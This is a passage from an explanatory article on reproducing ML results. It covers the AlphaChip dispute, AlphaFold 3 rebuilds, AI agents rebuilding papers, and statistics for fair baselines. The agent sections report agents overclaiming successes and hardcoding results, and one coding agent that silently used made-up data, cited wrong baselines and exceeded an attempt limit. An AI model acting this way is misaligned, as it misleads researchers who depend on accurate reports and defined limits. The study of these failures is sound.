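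### The objections, and the critics' answers

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego team had not run the method described in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues then repeated much of the work with newer code and more resources. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the updated study in December 2025.

Goldie and colleagues objected most strongly to the lack of pre-training. They compared it to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, when it had never seen a game. In the *Nature* experiments on Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results that a pre-trained network produced in six.

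The San Diego team answered that they could not repeat Google's pre-training, which used 20 confidential blocks. They also pointed to a statement in Google's repository that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than the published ones. Goldie and colleagues maintain that the code always supported pre-training, because pre-training only means running the method on several examples. That is a fair point about the software, but outsiders still lacked Google's training data, and anyone who believed the repository's statement had little reason to try pre-training.

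After Google released a pre-trained network, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on their designs. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, by statistically significant margins. Pre-training helped on a design made of four copies of Ariane, where training from scratch failed completely. But in another experiment, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as the pre-trained ones.

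This test doesn't quite match the advice that came with the release. According to The Decoder, Google's researchers recommend that users pre-train on blocks from their own application. The San Diego team tried something similar, pre-training on altered copies of the design they wanted to place, such as shifted or mirrored versions. Their network did worse than the one Google had trained on varied TPU blocks. A company with many modern blocks of its own might get better results than either.

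The second complaint was about computing power. The 2023 study used 26 processes to generate practice layouts, compared with 512 in *Nature*, and eight GPUs instead of 16. Cheng and colleagues replied that the number of processes mainly affects speed. Their system trained 2.6 times more slowly than Google's public Ariane example, which took 14 hours, so they allowed about 36 hours. They also cited a follow-up paper by Google researchers that recommended eight GPUs. The updated study raised the number of processes to 256, beyond which the team saw little gain in speed. It kept eight GPUs but used the same batch size as the *Nature* paper.

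Goldie and colleagues also argued that the team had stopped training too early. Training curves were available for four of the six cases. In two of them the loss had jumped partway through, and in the other two it was still falling when training ended. The updated study doubled the training length and made several attempts before counting a run as a failure.

Longer training did not solve every problem. When the team pre-trained on altered copies of MemPool, training succeeded with sets of three and four copies but failed with both sets of five and with the set of seven. The team asks how much more computing or training such sets would need, but its summary lists no remaining gap on convergence, which seems too confident.

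The fourth objection was that the 2023 study used test designs for 45 nm and 12 nm manufacturing processes, while the *Nature* paper used blocks for processes below 7 nm. Wiring problems differ between these processes, and Goldie and colleagues say the weights in the proxy cost may need adjusting for older processes. They also say the San Diego team did not provide the files needed to repeat its 45 nm results, despite more than ten requests.

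For the updated study, Cheng and colleagues converted Google's public 7 nm version of Ariane into a format that commercial software can read, and adapted their other designs to an academic 7 nm process. They published the code and data. On the four-Ariane design, which has 532 macros, simulated annealing again produced shorter wires and a lower proxy cost. Google has said it uses AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros, so size alone doesn't explain the result, though four copies of one processor are less varied than a real TPU block.

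The updated study also strengthened simulated annealing, partly with a 1994 technique that replaces poor runs with copies of better ones. The team may have put more effort into improving this baseline than into tuning AlphaChip. But the *Nature* team could also have used the decades-old technique, and the stronger baseline still used less computing power than AlphaChip. A professor working with a doctoral student, another academic, and one of the journal's reviewers independently replicated the simulated annealing results.

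### Two objections that led to new tests

Cheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that AlphaChip's wires were 7% to 10% shorter when the input included rough positions from commercial software. For the comparison without this information, they put all the parts at a single point. Goldie and colleagues rejected the finding and called this setup contrived, because it also spoiled the grouping of the standard cells. When they grouped the cells without using any positions, wirelength on a TPU block hardly changed, at 5,133 without the positions and 5,176 with them.

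The updated study, which used the newer network and longer training, no longer found the effect found in 2023. This is the clearest case in the dispute where further testing strengthened Google's position.

They also objected to the comparison with a commercial placer released after their work, since its developers could have learned from AlphaChip. The San Diego team answered that software versions released before the *Nature* paper already included the placer, and tested three versions. In Google's own blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the details, so outsiders cannot check these results.

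Experiments have largely answered the questions about pre-training, computing power and convergence for public chip designs. It is harder to determine whether those designs represent modern chips, because the best test cases are trade secrets.

### Markov's critique and *Nature*'s review

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, posted a critique in June 2023 and published a version in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. It drew on the *Nature* paper, the San Diego study and *Stronger Baselines*. Goldie and colleagues say the critique alleged irreproducible research practices, selective reporting and probable leakage of test data into training. They deny all of these allegations and say Markov gave no evidence for them.

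They add that Markov did not disclose that he co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. A Google committee had declined to publish that manuscript in 2022 because it judged that the experiments didn't support the conclusions. The San Diego study confirmed that simulated annealing and RePlAce both beat AlphaChip on the academic designs, but it could not confirm the manuscript's other conclusions.

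*Nature* had already corrected the paper in March 2022 to link to the code. In September 2023 it added a note saying it was investigating, and began a second round of peer review. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the pre-trained network on the same day.

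The review is evidence against the allegations of misconduct, but it doesn't establish how AlphaChip compares with a stronger version of simulated annealing. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. This is good evidence that Google's engineers find the layouts useful, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse.

Google also reports that a second team in the company replicated the *Nature* results before the code release. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by anyone else.

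### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from pseudocode

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) described it in *Nature* in May, with detailed pseudocode but no code or trained weights. Other researchers could use the model on a Google web server, at first for up to ten predictions a day. The server couldn't handle new drug-like molecules, so researchers couldn't use it to test one of the paper's central claims. One of the paper's reviewers said he had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it.

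Several groups set out to rebuild AlphaFold 3. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that Mohammed AlQuraishi's group, which had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold, was starting from the pseudocode. The group wanted a version that others could train, for example on a company's private data. Baidu's HelixFold3, Chai Discovery's Chai-1 and the academic model Boltz-1 appeared in 2024, and ByteDance's Protenix followed in January 2025.

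AlphaFold 3's pseudocode was detailed but still left gaps in the specification. Ligo, a start-up that designs enzymes, found one in the part of the model that processes related protein sequences. This part keeps one table of numbers for the sequences and another for pairs of positions in the molecule, and it passes only the pair table to the next stage. In the pseudocode, each block passes information from the sequence table to the pair table, then updates the sequence table. In the last block, the update to the sequence table comes too late to affect the prediction.

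Ligo considered two explanations. The order could be a mistake, and swapping the two steps to match a similar part of AlphaFold 2 would fix it. Or the blocks could all share the same weights, which would make the last update unnecessary. The paper calls the blocks "homogeneous", which could mean that they share weights or only that they share a design. Ligo swapped the steps. It also reported that the paper's scaling factor for the training loss doesn't bring the loss to the standard size of one.

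The Protenix team also clarified ambiguous descriptions and corrected typographical errors while rebuilding AlphaFold 3 in PyTorch, according to a training course by EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute.

Other differences were deliberate. Chai-1 can predict a structure from a single protein sequence, without searching a database for related ones, and users can give it known chemical or biological constraints. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, learned from simulations of moving molecules as well as from fixed structures, and users can tell it which experimental method to imitate. When one of these models scores differently from AlphaFold 3, a single benchmark score therefore can't separate rebuild error from the effects of deliberate changes.

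### What the later release made possible

In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3. Researchers can request the trained weights from the company, which restricts their use. The code can settle questions about the model's design, such as the order of the two steps or whether blocks share weights. It doesn't include the training program, so it can't resolve the problem with the loss, and anyone who wants to train a faithful copy still depends partly on the paper.

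Researchers could now also run the original beside the rebuilds. *PoseX* (2025), a benchmark of how well programs fit drug-like molecules into proteins, includes local runs of AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1. It reports the software versions and uses the top-ranked prediction from each program. It ran AlphaFold 3 with only one random seed, and more seeds might have raised the score, but other groups can see this choice and change it.

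*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compares AlphaFold 3's output on three kinds of processor and finds that the top prediction can differ between them even with the same random seed. A small mismatch between a rebuild and the original on one molecule therefore doesn't prove that the rebuild contains a mistake.

Access to predictions can also reveal weaknesses that a rebuild shares with the original. Goddard and Croll (2026) found chemical errors in more than half of the small molecules predicted by AlphaFold 3, OpenFold 3 and Boltz-2. For instance, AlphaFold 3 predicted the puckered ring of cyclohexane as the flat ring of benzene, a different substance. Because the original has the same problem, the cause is more likely to be the shared design or training data than faulty rebuilding. A benchmark that only compares the models' average accuracy could miss the problem.

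The early rebuilds and their first successors generally performed worse than AlphaFold 3 on the tasks it does best. EMBL-EBI describes Boltz-2 as competitive with Chai-1 and Protenix but slightly behind AlphaFold 3, especially at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets.

That changed in February 2026, when ByteDance released Protenix-v1 and claimed that it outperformed AlphaFold 3 on a range of benchmarks, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). ByteDance said the two models had the same cutoff date for training data, were similar in size and used the same amount of computing per prediction. Without those controls, a newer model could score higher by learning from more recent structures or by choosing the best of more attempts.

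Protenix-v2 followed in April, according to the references in *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026). In Tamarind Bio's own tests, described in its *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, Protenix-v2 and two other new models, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE, beat AlphaFold 3. The company sells access to such models, but it also says many earlier claims to match or beat AlphaFold 3 failed under independent testing.

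These results show that AlphaFold 3 is no longer the strongest baseline. But the newer models include later improvements, so their scores aren't evidence that an exact implementation of the 2024 pseudocode would match AlphaFold 3's published scores.

### Who has to explain a low score

When a rebuild scores lower than the original paper reported, either the paper overstated its result or the rebuild is worse. With AlphaFold 3, researchers could investigate by running both models on the same molecule. The server made this possible in a limited way from the start, and the released weights made it much easier. If the original does well and the rebuild doesn't, the rebuilders have to find out why.

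Outsiders had no comparable access to AlphaChip until 2024. Google had published a training curve and final costs for Ariane, but only summary figures for the TPU blocks. Outsiders now have a pre-trained network but still can't run it on the blocks in the *Nature* paper.

Protein researchers also have better test sets than chip researchers. Laboratories keep publishing new structures, so anyone can test a model on those published after it was trained and measure how far each prediction is from the experimental result. Chip companies keep modern designs secret, and chip researchers disagree about what to measure, since a layout can have short wires but poor timing.

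The proxy cost doesn't resolve this. In 15 AlphaChip layouts from the 2023 study, its rank correlation with the final measures of wirelength, power and timing was at most 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Goldie and colleagues agree that the correlation in those data is weak, but point out that the study included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, a narrow range that may have hidden a stronger relationship.

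Before reporting that a method failed, critics should show that they can reproduce at least one known result. Cheng and colleagues did this with Google's public Ariane example, where their training curve and final costs closely matched Google's. A Google engineer called their result "very close to ours". Goldie and colleagues reply that the match covered one design without pre-training. The match therefore shows that Cheng's team ran the released code correctly, but not that this code performed as well as the system in *Nature*.

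After a check like that, the original authors should show that the differences they list are large enough to change the result. Goldie and colleagues had evidence from their own designs that pre-training and extra computing help, but they did not measure how much either would have changed the San Diego scores. They could not repeat the 45 nm tests without the files they had asked for. They did run a new experiment on the initial positions, which made their case on that point much stronger.

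The remaining disagreement is mostly about confidential TPU blocks, which only Google can test. Google could reveal little about the chips by running the improved simulated annealing program on them and publishing only each score relative to AlphaChip's, as the San Diego team did for its confidential 12 nm designs. Until Google or someone with similar designs publishes such a test, Google should bear the burden of proving AlphaChip's advantage on modern chips.

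## AI agents that rebuild papers

Several groups of specialists spent months rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from its pseudocode. Researchers now also give this kind of work to AI agents, language models that can write files, run commands and read the output. An agent can try to rebuild a paper for a few dollars, but most attempts in tests so far have failed, especially on papers without public code.

### How an agent rebuilds a paper

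Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, describe a system that works in four stages:

1. It splits the paper into sections and lists everything the code has to do, such as computing a certain loss or cleaning the data in a certain way. It also indexes public code from related papers, while a blocklist keeps it away from the official code.
2. It groups the requirements into small packages of work, attaches related code to each package and plans the files.
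3. It writes the files one at a time, noting which requirement each part meets and which choices it had to infer.
4. It runs the code, checks it separately against the list of requirements, and makes repairs for up to five rounds.

The related code helps fill gaps in a paper's description. If authors write only that they used a benchmark's standard data augmentation (random changes to the training examples), the system can look up what that usually means in code from the papers they cite. This is a sensible guess, but if the authors did something else, the rebuild contains a mistake that looks well supported.

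The separate check in the fourth stage is meant to catch code that runs but doesn't faithfully implement the paper. As examples, Hu and colleagues give code that replaces the paper's algorithm with a generic training loop or changes a term in the loss.

### Scores on PaperBench

The best-known test of this skill is PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Agents have to rebuild 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the official code. A language model grades each result against a list of weighted requirements that OpenAI wrote with the papers' authors. The best agent in the original tests, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%.

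Newer systems score much higher on PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version of PaperBench that grades the code but not the results it produces. Hu and colleagues list scores of 45.1% for PaperCoder, 73.5% for DeepCode and 73.7% for their own ReproAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With one run per paper, ReproAgent's 0.2-point lead over DeepCode means very little. Hu and colleagues copied the other systems' scores from earlier reports, each with its own language model and time limit, so part of ReproAgent's lead over PaperCoder may come from a better language model.

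A rebuild can score high on this kind of test and still be unusable as a baseline. If it meets 19 of 20 equally weighted requirements, it scores 95%, even if it misses the step that makes the method work.

Researchers have also begun to train agents for replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) presents Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that uses coding agents as tools. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks excluded from its training. An automated judge supplied the reward during training, and its verdicts agreed with human assessments. If the same judge also graded these tasks, Faraday had an advantage because it had been trained to score well with that judge.

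### RECLAIM: the same test with and without code

RECLAIM, the September 2026 benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues, is stricter, because an agent succeeds only if it obtains the published result. The benchmark contains 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 in three tiers, according to what the authors released:

| Tier | Released by the authors | The agent's task | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
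| Run | Code, data and weights | Run the model | 34 | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 33 | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Write the code from the paper | 33 | 15% |

Before any agent started, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one experiment from each paper, the one that needed the least computing while still supporting the main claim, and set a tolerance around its score. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that connect images and text, the target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agents received the target score but had to find the settings that produced it in the paper or the code. Each agent also had a time limit on an H100, a powerful GPU, based on an estimate of what the experiment needed and capped at 96 hours.

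DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2 each attempted every paper once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two tiers. Muse Spark 1.2 did best in the third, reproducing five of the 33 results to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's four. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and the rates probably understate what the best agents can do.

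The drop in reproduction rates when code is missing may last longer than the rates themselves. All four agents did worst in the Reimplement tier, where they had no code. Together they reproduced 13 of 132 results there (10%), compared with 60 of 268 (22%) in the two tiers with code. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone, the difference between the Run and Reimplement tiers is statistically clear, but the difference between Run and Retrain is not.

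Missing code may not explain the whole drop, because the tiers contain different papers. The models may also have seen some of the released code during training. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the rates in the first two tiers.

More surprisingly, every agent failed on most RECLAIM papers even when the authors had released everything. Recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code, but its creators included only papers whose code was known to work. RECLAIM's papers are closer to what researchers find when they look for a baseline.

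Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a score outside the tolerance. No person has tried to reproduce these results on the same computers, so the researchers can't tell whether the cause was the agent's mistake, chance or an error in the paper.

### Stopping early and skipping checks

The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budgets. On the 12 papers with the largest budgets, the agents used only 6% of their time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. The budgets reflected how much time each experiment was expected to need, so in many of these attempts the agents probably never ran the full experiment.

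The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of those 63 runs, 38 were in the Reimplement tier. In another 46 runs, the agent ran the wrong experiment. The agents that succeeded without official code compared each rebuilt component with a number in the paper before using much computing time on it.

The two stronger agents skipped these checks less often than the two weaker ones, but they were no less likely to measure the wrong released file. That mistake occurred in 38 runs, 28 of them by MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. For seven papers, the released settings contradicted the paper, so an agent that trusted either source could go wrong.

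Many failed runs still got fairly close. In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached at least a partial result on 22 of 33 papers and fully reproduced nine of them. A partial result is more dangerous in a benchmark comparison than a crash, because it can produce a believable score that is too low.

The agents also judged their own work poorly. Overall, they claimed 128 successes, while the benchmark's grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had only 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. Researchers therefore can't correct for the problem just by assuming that agents exaggerate.

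The grader was another language model, Claude Sonnet 5. It treated each agent's report as unverified and traced every number back to the run that produced it. When the logs were unclear, it recalculated scores from the saved output, but it did not repeat any experiments. An agent that copied a number from the paper or hardcoded a result scored zero.

Three people graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the model's grades. Salunkhe and colleagues report agreement with an F1 score of 0.82, which they calculated for the verdict that a run had succeeded:

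**F1 = 2 × (runs both passed) / (runs the model passed + runs the people passed)**

The model passed 73 runs. If the people also passed 73, they and the model agreed on about 60 of those passes, and each passed about 13 runs that the other failed. This agreement is enough to show that most attempts failed, but it leaves more doubt about the Reimplement tier, where the best agent's 15% represents five runs. Only one person graded each run, so it is also unclear how often two people would have agreed.

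### Gaps that models overlook

One likely reason for these failures is that models often don't realise a description is incomplete. Ma and colleagues sorted real specification gaps into ten categories and tested how 13 language models handle them. In one task, a model had to find the gap in a description. In another, the researchers pointed out the gap and the model had to propose a way to fill it, such as asking the authors a question or inspecting a file. The table shows the results for six of the models on real gaps.

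| Model | Found the gap | Proposed a useful way to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.8% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.4% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5% | 53.4% |

The figures in the middle column somewhat understate how well the models found gaps, because a model also had to assign each gap to the right category, and the figures are averages over categories. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol only had to describe the gaps, it found fewer than half of them (40.5%), although the task made clear that something was missing.

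An agent rebuilding a paper gets no such hint. Ma and colleagues also tested this situation by asking models whether a description was complete enough to implement. Random guessing would score about 50% if complete and incomplete descriptions were equally common. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.5%, and ten of the 13 models scored below 50%. In a separate test, adding the missing detail raised the share of descriptions that counted as ready to implement from 14% to 98%, so an agent could often have solved the problem by asking one good question.

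Models seem to do better when they can compare a paper with its code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent inspect 100 randomly chosen papers, 87 of which had code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged only 10% to be wrong or trivial.

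That check shows that false alarms were uncommon, but it didn't measure how many problems the agent missed. In another study, cited by Hu and colleagues, strong language models detected only 46.7% of the real discrepancies between papers and their code. Agents most need help with papers that have no code, where this comparison is impossible.

### The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge

From July 15 to August 2, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a much larger experiment. Participants chose papers from that year's ICML conference, had coding agents test the papers' claims, and published logbooks of the results (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). An automated judge assessed the logbooks, and the organisers checked the prizewinners.

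Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the organisers extracted 35,908 claims from 2,226 papers, and 1,221 participants then produced 6,816 logbooks on those papers. The categories below overlap.

| Result | Share of the 2,226 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Paper fully reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
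| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 11% (242 papers) |

The conflicts are especially relevant to baselines because they show that two groups can give the same paper to capable agents and reach different conclusions about whether it holds up. The 11% may be an underestimate, since a conflict can arise only if more than one team tested a paper.

The challenge's rules could explain some of the disagreement. Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for fully reproducing or refuting a claim and one point for a small-scale test. Participants could replace an expensive language model with a similar open one and still earn full points if they documented the change and the original model wasn't the paper's own contribution. Two full reproductions of the same claim could therefore have used different models.

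The ranking by total points also rewarded people who covered many papers quickly. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, measured whether a hosted language model solved more problems when it had several attempts at each. Its author used this as a stand-in for testing a paper's claims about better reasoning and lower cost, and expected one point for each of four claims. A test like this provides little evidence about the paper's own method. According to Abid, small-scale tests and missing files left many claims undecided.

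Participants in the challenge found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function that differed between the theory and the code. In another paper, the padding used to make texts in a batch equally long had distorted the evaluation. Some authors confirmed the problems and began corrections. But human reviewers found that other supposed refutations were wrong, so an agent's failure to reproduce a result is only a reason to investigate further.

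Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) describes a smaller review by SAI, a venture co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan. SAI looked at the 168 ICML papers chosen for oral presentation, about 0.7% of all submissions, and completed reproductions of 105. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of those papers and more than 80% in only eight. The problems included results that did not match, but also code that would not run, missing files and incomplete instructions, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a paper's claims are false.

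### Cheaper baselines and less visible mistakes

Agents make rerunning a baseline much cheaper. The average RECLAIM attempt cost $12.21, including GPU time, which works out to $66 per confirmed success. A group with ten baselines could have an agent try the official code of each for about $120, which weakens one of the usual reasons for copying scores from earlier papers.

These prices apply to a single result, chosen partly because it was cheap, and to fairly inexpensive models. Huxiu gives a median cost of about $8,900 for reproducing a whole paper, with 17 papers above $100,000. A results table usually needs only one or two scores from each earlier paper, so reproducing them should cost closer to RECLAIM's figures, though tuning would add to that.

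The bigger problem is that agents make a wrong rebuild harder to notice. Researchers who spend weeks rebuilding a model themselves usually remember where they had to guess. If they delegate the work to an agent, they may see only a program that runs and a plausible score.

In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) gave Claude Code 11 published algorithms and asked it to reproduce each baseline and then beat it. The agent reported success in all 11 cases, each within a working day, but Suwannik did not check its code line by line.

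Several of these comparisons had problems also common in human work. For a network-security method, the original simulator was not public, so the agent wrote a simpler one. It then compared its new method's score on 50 networks in that simulator with a published score on 200 networks in the original. In another case, the agent took the score it was trying to beat from the wrong row of a results table. It also sometimes used the wrong data files or made-up data, and gave no warning because the results looked plausible.

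Suwannik allowed the agent up to 20 attempts to beat each baseline and told it to stop as soon as it succeeded. On one task it made 38 attempts despite the limit. Suwannik did not ask it to tune the baselines, so unequal tuning may also skew these comparisons.

Studies differ in whether they let an agent see the published results. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) hide them. Their agents rebuild analyses from social-science papers using only a description of the methods and the original data, and a separate program compares every number with the published one. An agent therefore can't copy the results or adjust its code until they match. But it also can't use them to catch its own mistakes, as the successful agents in RECLAIM did.

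Because agents' rebuilds cost little, a group can also commission several of the same baseline. If their scores differ, at least one rebuild is wrong or the paper omits a necessary detail. Matching scores are weaker evidence of a correct rebuild than they seem, because agents based on the same language model may all make the same wrong guess about a missing detail.

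## How to check a rebuild and report a fair comparison

A rebuild can go wrong in its code, training, tuning or evaluation, and no single test covers all four. The steps below start by checking the rebuild against the original and end by comparing it with the new model, because a mistake found late can invalidate every earlier run.

1. **Match the size and any released weights.** Count the rebuild's parameters and compare the total with the paper's. A GRU4Rec rebuild without shared embeddings stores two embeddings per item instead of one, so the count would expose it. A double softmax adds no parameters, so the count would miss it. If the authors released trained weights, load them into the rebuild and run the original test. A matching score supports the model's structure and input processing, but it reveals nothing about the training code.
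2. **Reproduce a published number before changing anything.** Use the original dataset, split, metric and settings. This step tests the training as well as the model, so it catches more than any other. It doesn't show where an error lies, and two errors can cancel out. Gundersen and colleagues also accept a different score if it leads to the same conclusion, which makes sense for testing a finding but is too loose for a baseline.
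3. **List every element as matching, deviating or unknown.** Note the evidence for each entry, such as a line of code or a sentence in the paper. A list like this exposed the errors in Singh's rebuild of LeWorldModel. A list can't include a step that the authors never disclosed.
4. **Ask the authors about the unknown elements.** A precise question, such as whether the learning rate fell to zero or to a tenth of its peak, is easier to answer than a general request for help. The answer may still be wrong if the authors remember a later version of their code.
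5. **Vary the choices that remain unknown.** Train the baseline under each plausible reading and report the range of scores. If the new model beats all of them, the missing detail probably doesn't affect the conclusion. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, so most groups will have to change one at a time and may miss options that only work together.
6. **Tune both methods under a stated budget.** Report the number of trials, the search ranges and the computing time, since extra trials alone can produce a lead. Tuning can partly hide a mistake in the code, so it should come after the second step.
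7. **Run several seeds of each final model.** The spread shows how much of a lead could be chance. It can't expose a mistake that affects every run.

### What the repeated runs should vary

Changing only the seed leaves out part of the variation in scores, because they also depend on which examples are in the training and test sets. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared the sources of variation on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. They varied each source 200 times while keeping the others fixed.

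Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data. The researchers also repeated the entire hyperparameter search 20 times with each of several search methods. On average, differences between searches caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights. A group that tunes a baseline once and reruns it with five seeds therefore measures only part of the uncertainty.

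Adding more runs of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Runs that share a data split or a set of hyperparameters tend to come out too high or too low together. If each run has variance *V* and any two runs have correlation *ρ*, the average of *k* runs has variance

**V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k**

Even a correlation of 0.1 between runs makes the average of 100 runs only about as precise as the average of nine independent ones. In the experiments, 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights were at best as precise as two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning. Varying the data split and all other random choices except the tuning worked much better on most tasks and took no more time. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own hyperparameter search.

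A published score usually comes from one fixed data split, so a group checking a rebuild against that score should keep the split and change only the random seeds. To claim that a new model is better in general, the group needs to test it on several splits or datasets.

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often researchers would reach the wrong conclusion. When they compared single runs and required a lead as large as a typical published improvement, they declared a winner in about 10% of cases with no real difference and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. They recommend counting how often the new method wins across paired runs, and accepting it as better only if the results show that it wins more than half the time and are compatible with a win rate of at least 75%. This rule declared a winner in about 5% of cases with no real difference and missed about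 30% of the important improvements. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation.

More recent guidance looks at differences between tasks. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared up to 20 top models on each of ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of three checks:

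- Its lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences across tasks.
- It won on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the ranking would require removing more than a fifth of the tasks.

Oh's 60% threshold applies to wins across tasks, while the 75% threshold in the 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues applies to wins across repeated runs. Oh calls the 60% threshold more lenient, but the two percentages measure different things, since a model can win every rerun of one task and still lose on most of the others.

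### When a rebuild is close enough

If a rebuild scores slightly below the original and a standard significance test finds no difference, the two may still differ, because a test with two or three runs per side can detect only large differences. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is too large to accept, and the two models count as equivalent only if the data rule that out. Drug regulators have long used such tests to compare generic medicines with the originals. Knopov and Shvai (2026) adapt them to training runs in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*.

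Before seeing any scores, the group chooses a tolerance *δ*, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. For a baseline, this should be well below the lead the group hopes to claim. A rebuild error of 0.5 points could explain a quarter of a two-point lead, but all of a half-point lead. The group then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two average scores:

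**difference ± t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)**

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of runs. The value of *t* comes from a standard table and is larger when there are fewer runs. The rebuild passes if the whole interval lies between −*δ* and *δ*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

The formula needs only averages, standard deviations and numbers of runs, so a group can use it without the original code if the paper reports these figures. In the film recommender example, suppose the 2022 paper reports an average of 31.0 over five runs on its own dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The group adds the step it had forgotten, and its rebuild averages 30.9 over five runs with the same standard deviation. The group expects to claim a lead of about two points, so it has set the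 tolerance at 0.5.

The square root is √(0.09/5 + 0.09/5), or 0.19, and *t* is 1.86, so the interval extends 0.35 points either side of −0.1. The rebuild passes. With fewer runs, the same averages and standard deviations would not be enough:

| Runs of the original | Runs of the rebuild | 90% interval for the difference | Within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.45 to 0.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | −0.98 to 0.78 | Not shown |
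| 1 | 5 | −0.80 to 0.60 | Not shown |

A standard significance test would find no difference in any of the three cases. The case in the last row is common because many papers report a single run. That row assumes that the original varies as much as the rebuild. Even hundreds of extra runs of the rebuild would not make this case pass, because the one published score would still be uncertain.

Knopov and Shvai give a real example in which one of them had trained an image model with two methods, twice each. The score measured how well the model recognised unfamiliar kinds of image, with 1 being perfect. The averages were 0.702 and 0.708, and the tolerance was 0.01. The interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, which extends beyond the tolerance, so the experiment could not show equivalence. In a simulation with the same spread, comparisons with two runs per method passed only about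 3% of the time, even when the methods were equal.

They also derive a formula for the number of runs needed. For an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference, it comes to roughly

**n ≈ 17 × (s/δ)²**

runs per method. A correction for small samples raises the result slightly, to 12 in their example. If the true difference were as large as the observed one, they would need about 42. In the film example, a tolerance of 0.5 points takes about eight runs per side, so the group was somewhat lucky to pass with five. A tolerance of 0.1 would take more than 150.

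The standard deviation can vary widely between tasks, even when the training recipe stays the same. For a set of 25 language models, it was 0.2 percentage points on one task and 6.1 on another. On the second task, showing that two methods are within one point of each other would take about 636 runs of each. If the group can't do that many runs, it has to accept a looser tolerance or acknowledge that it can't show equivalence.

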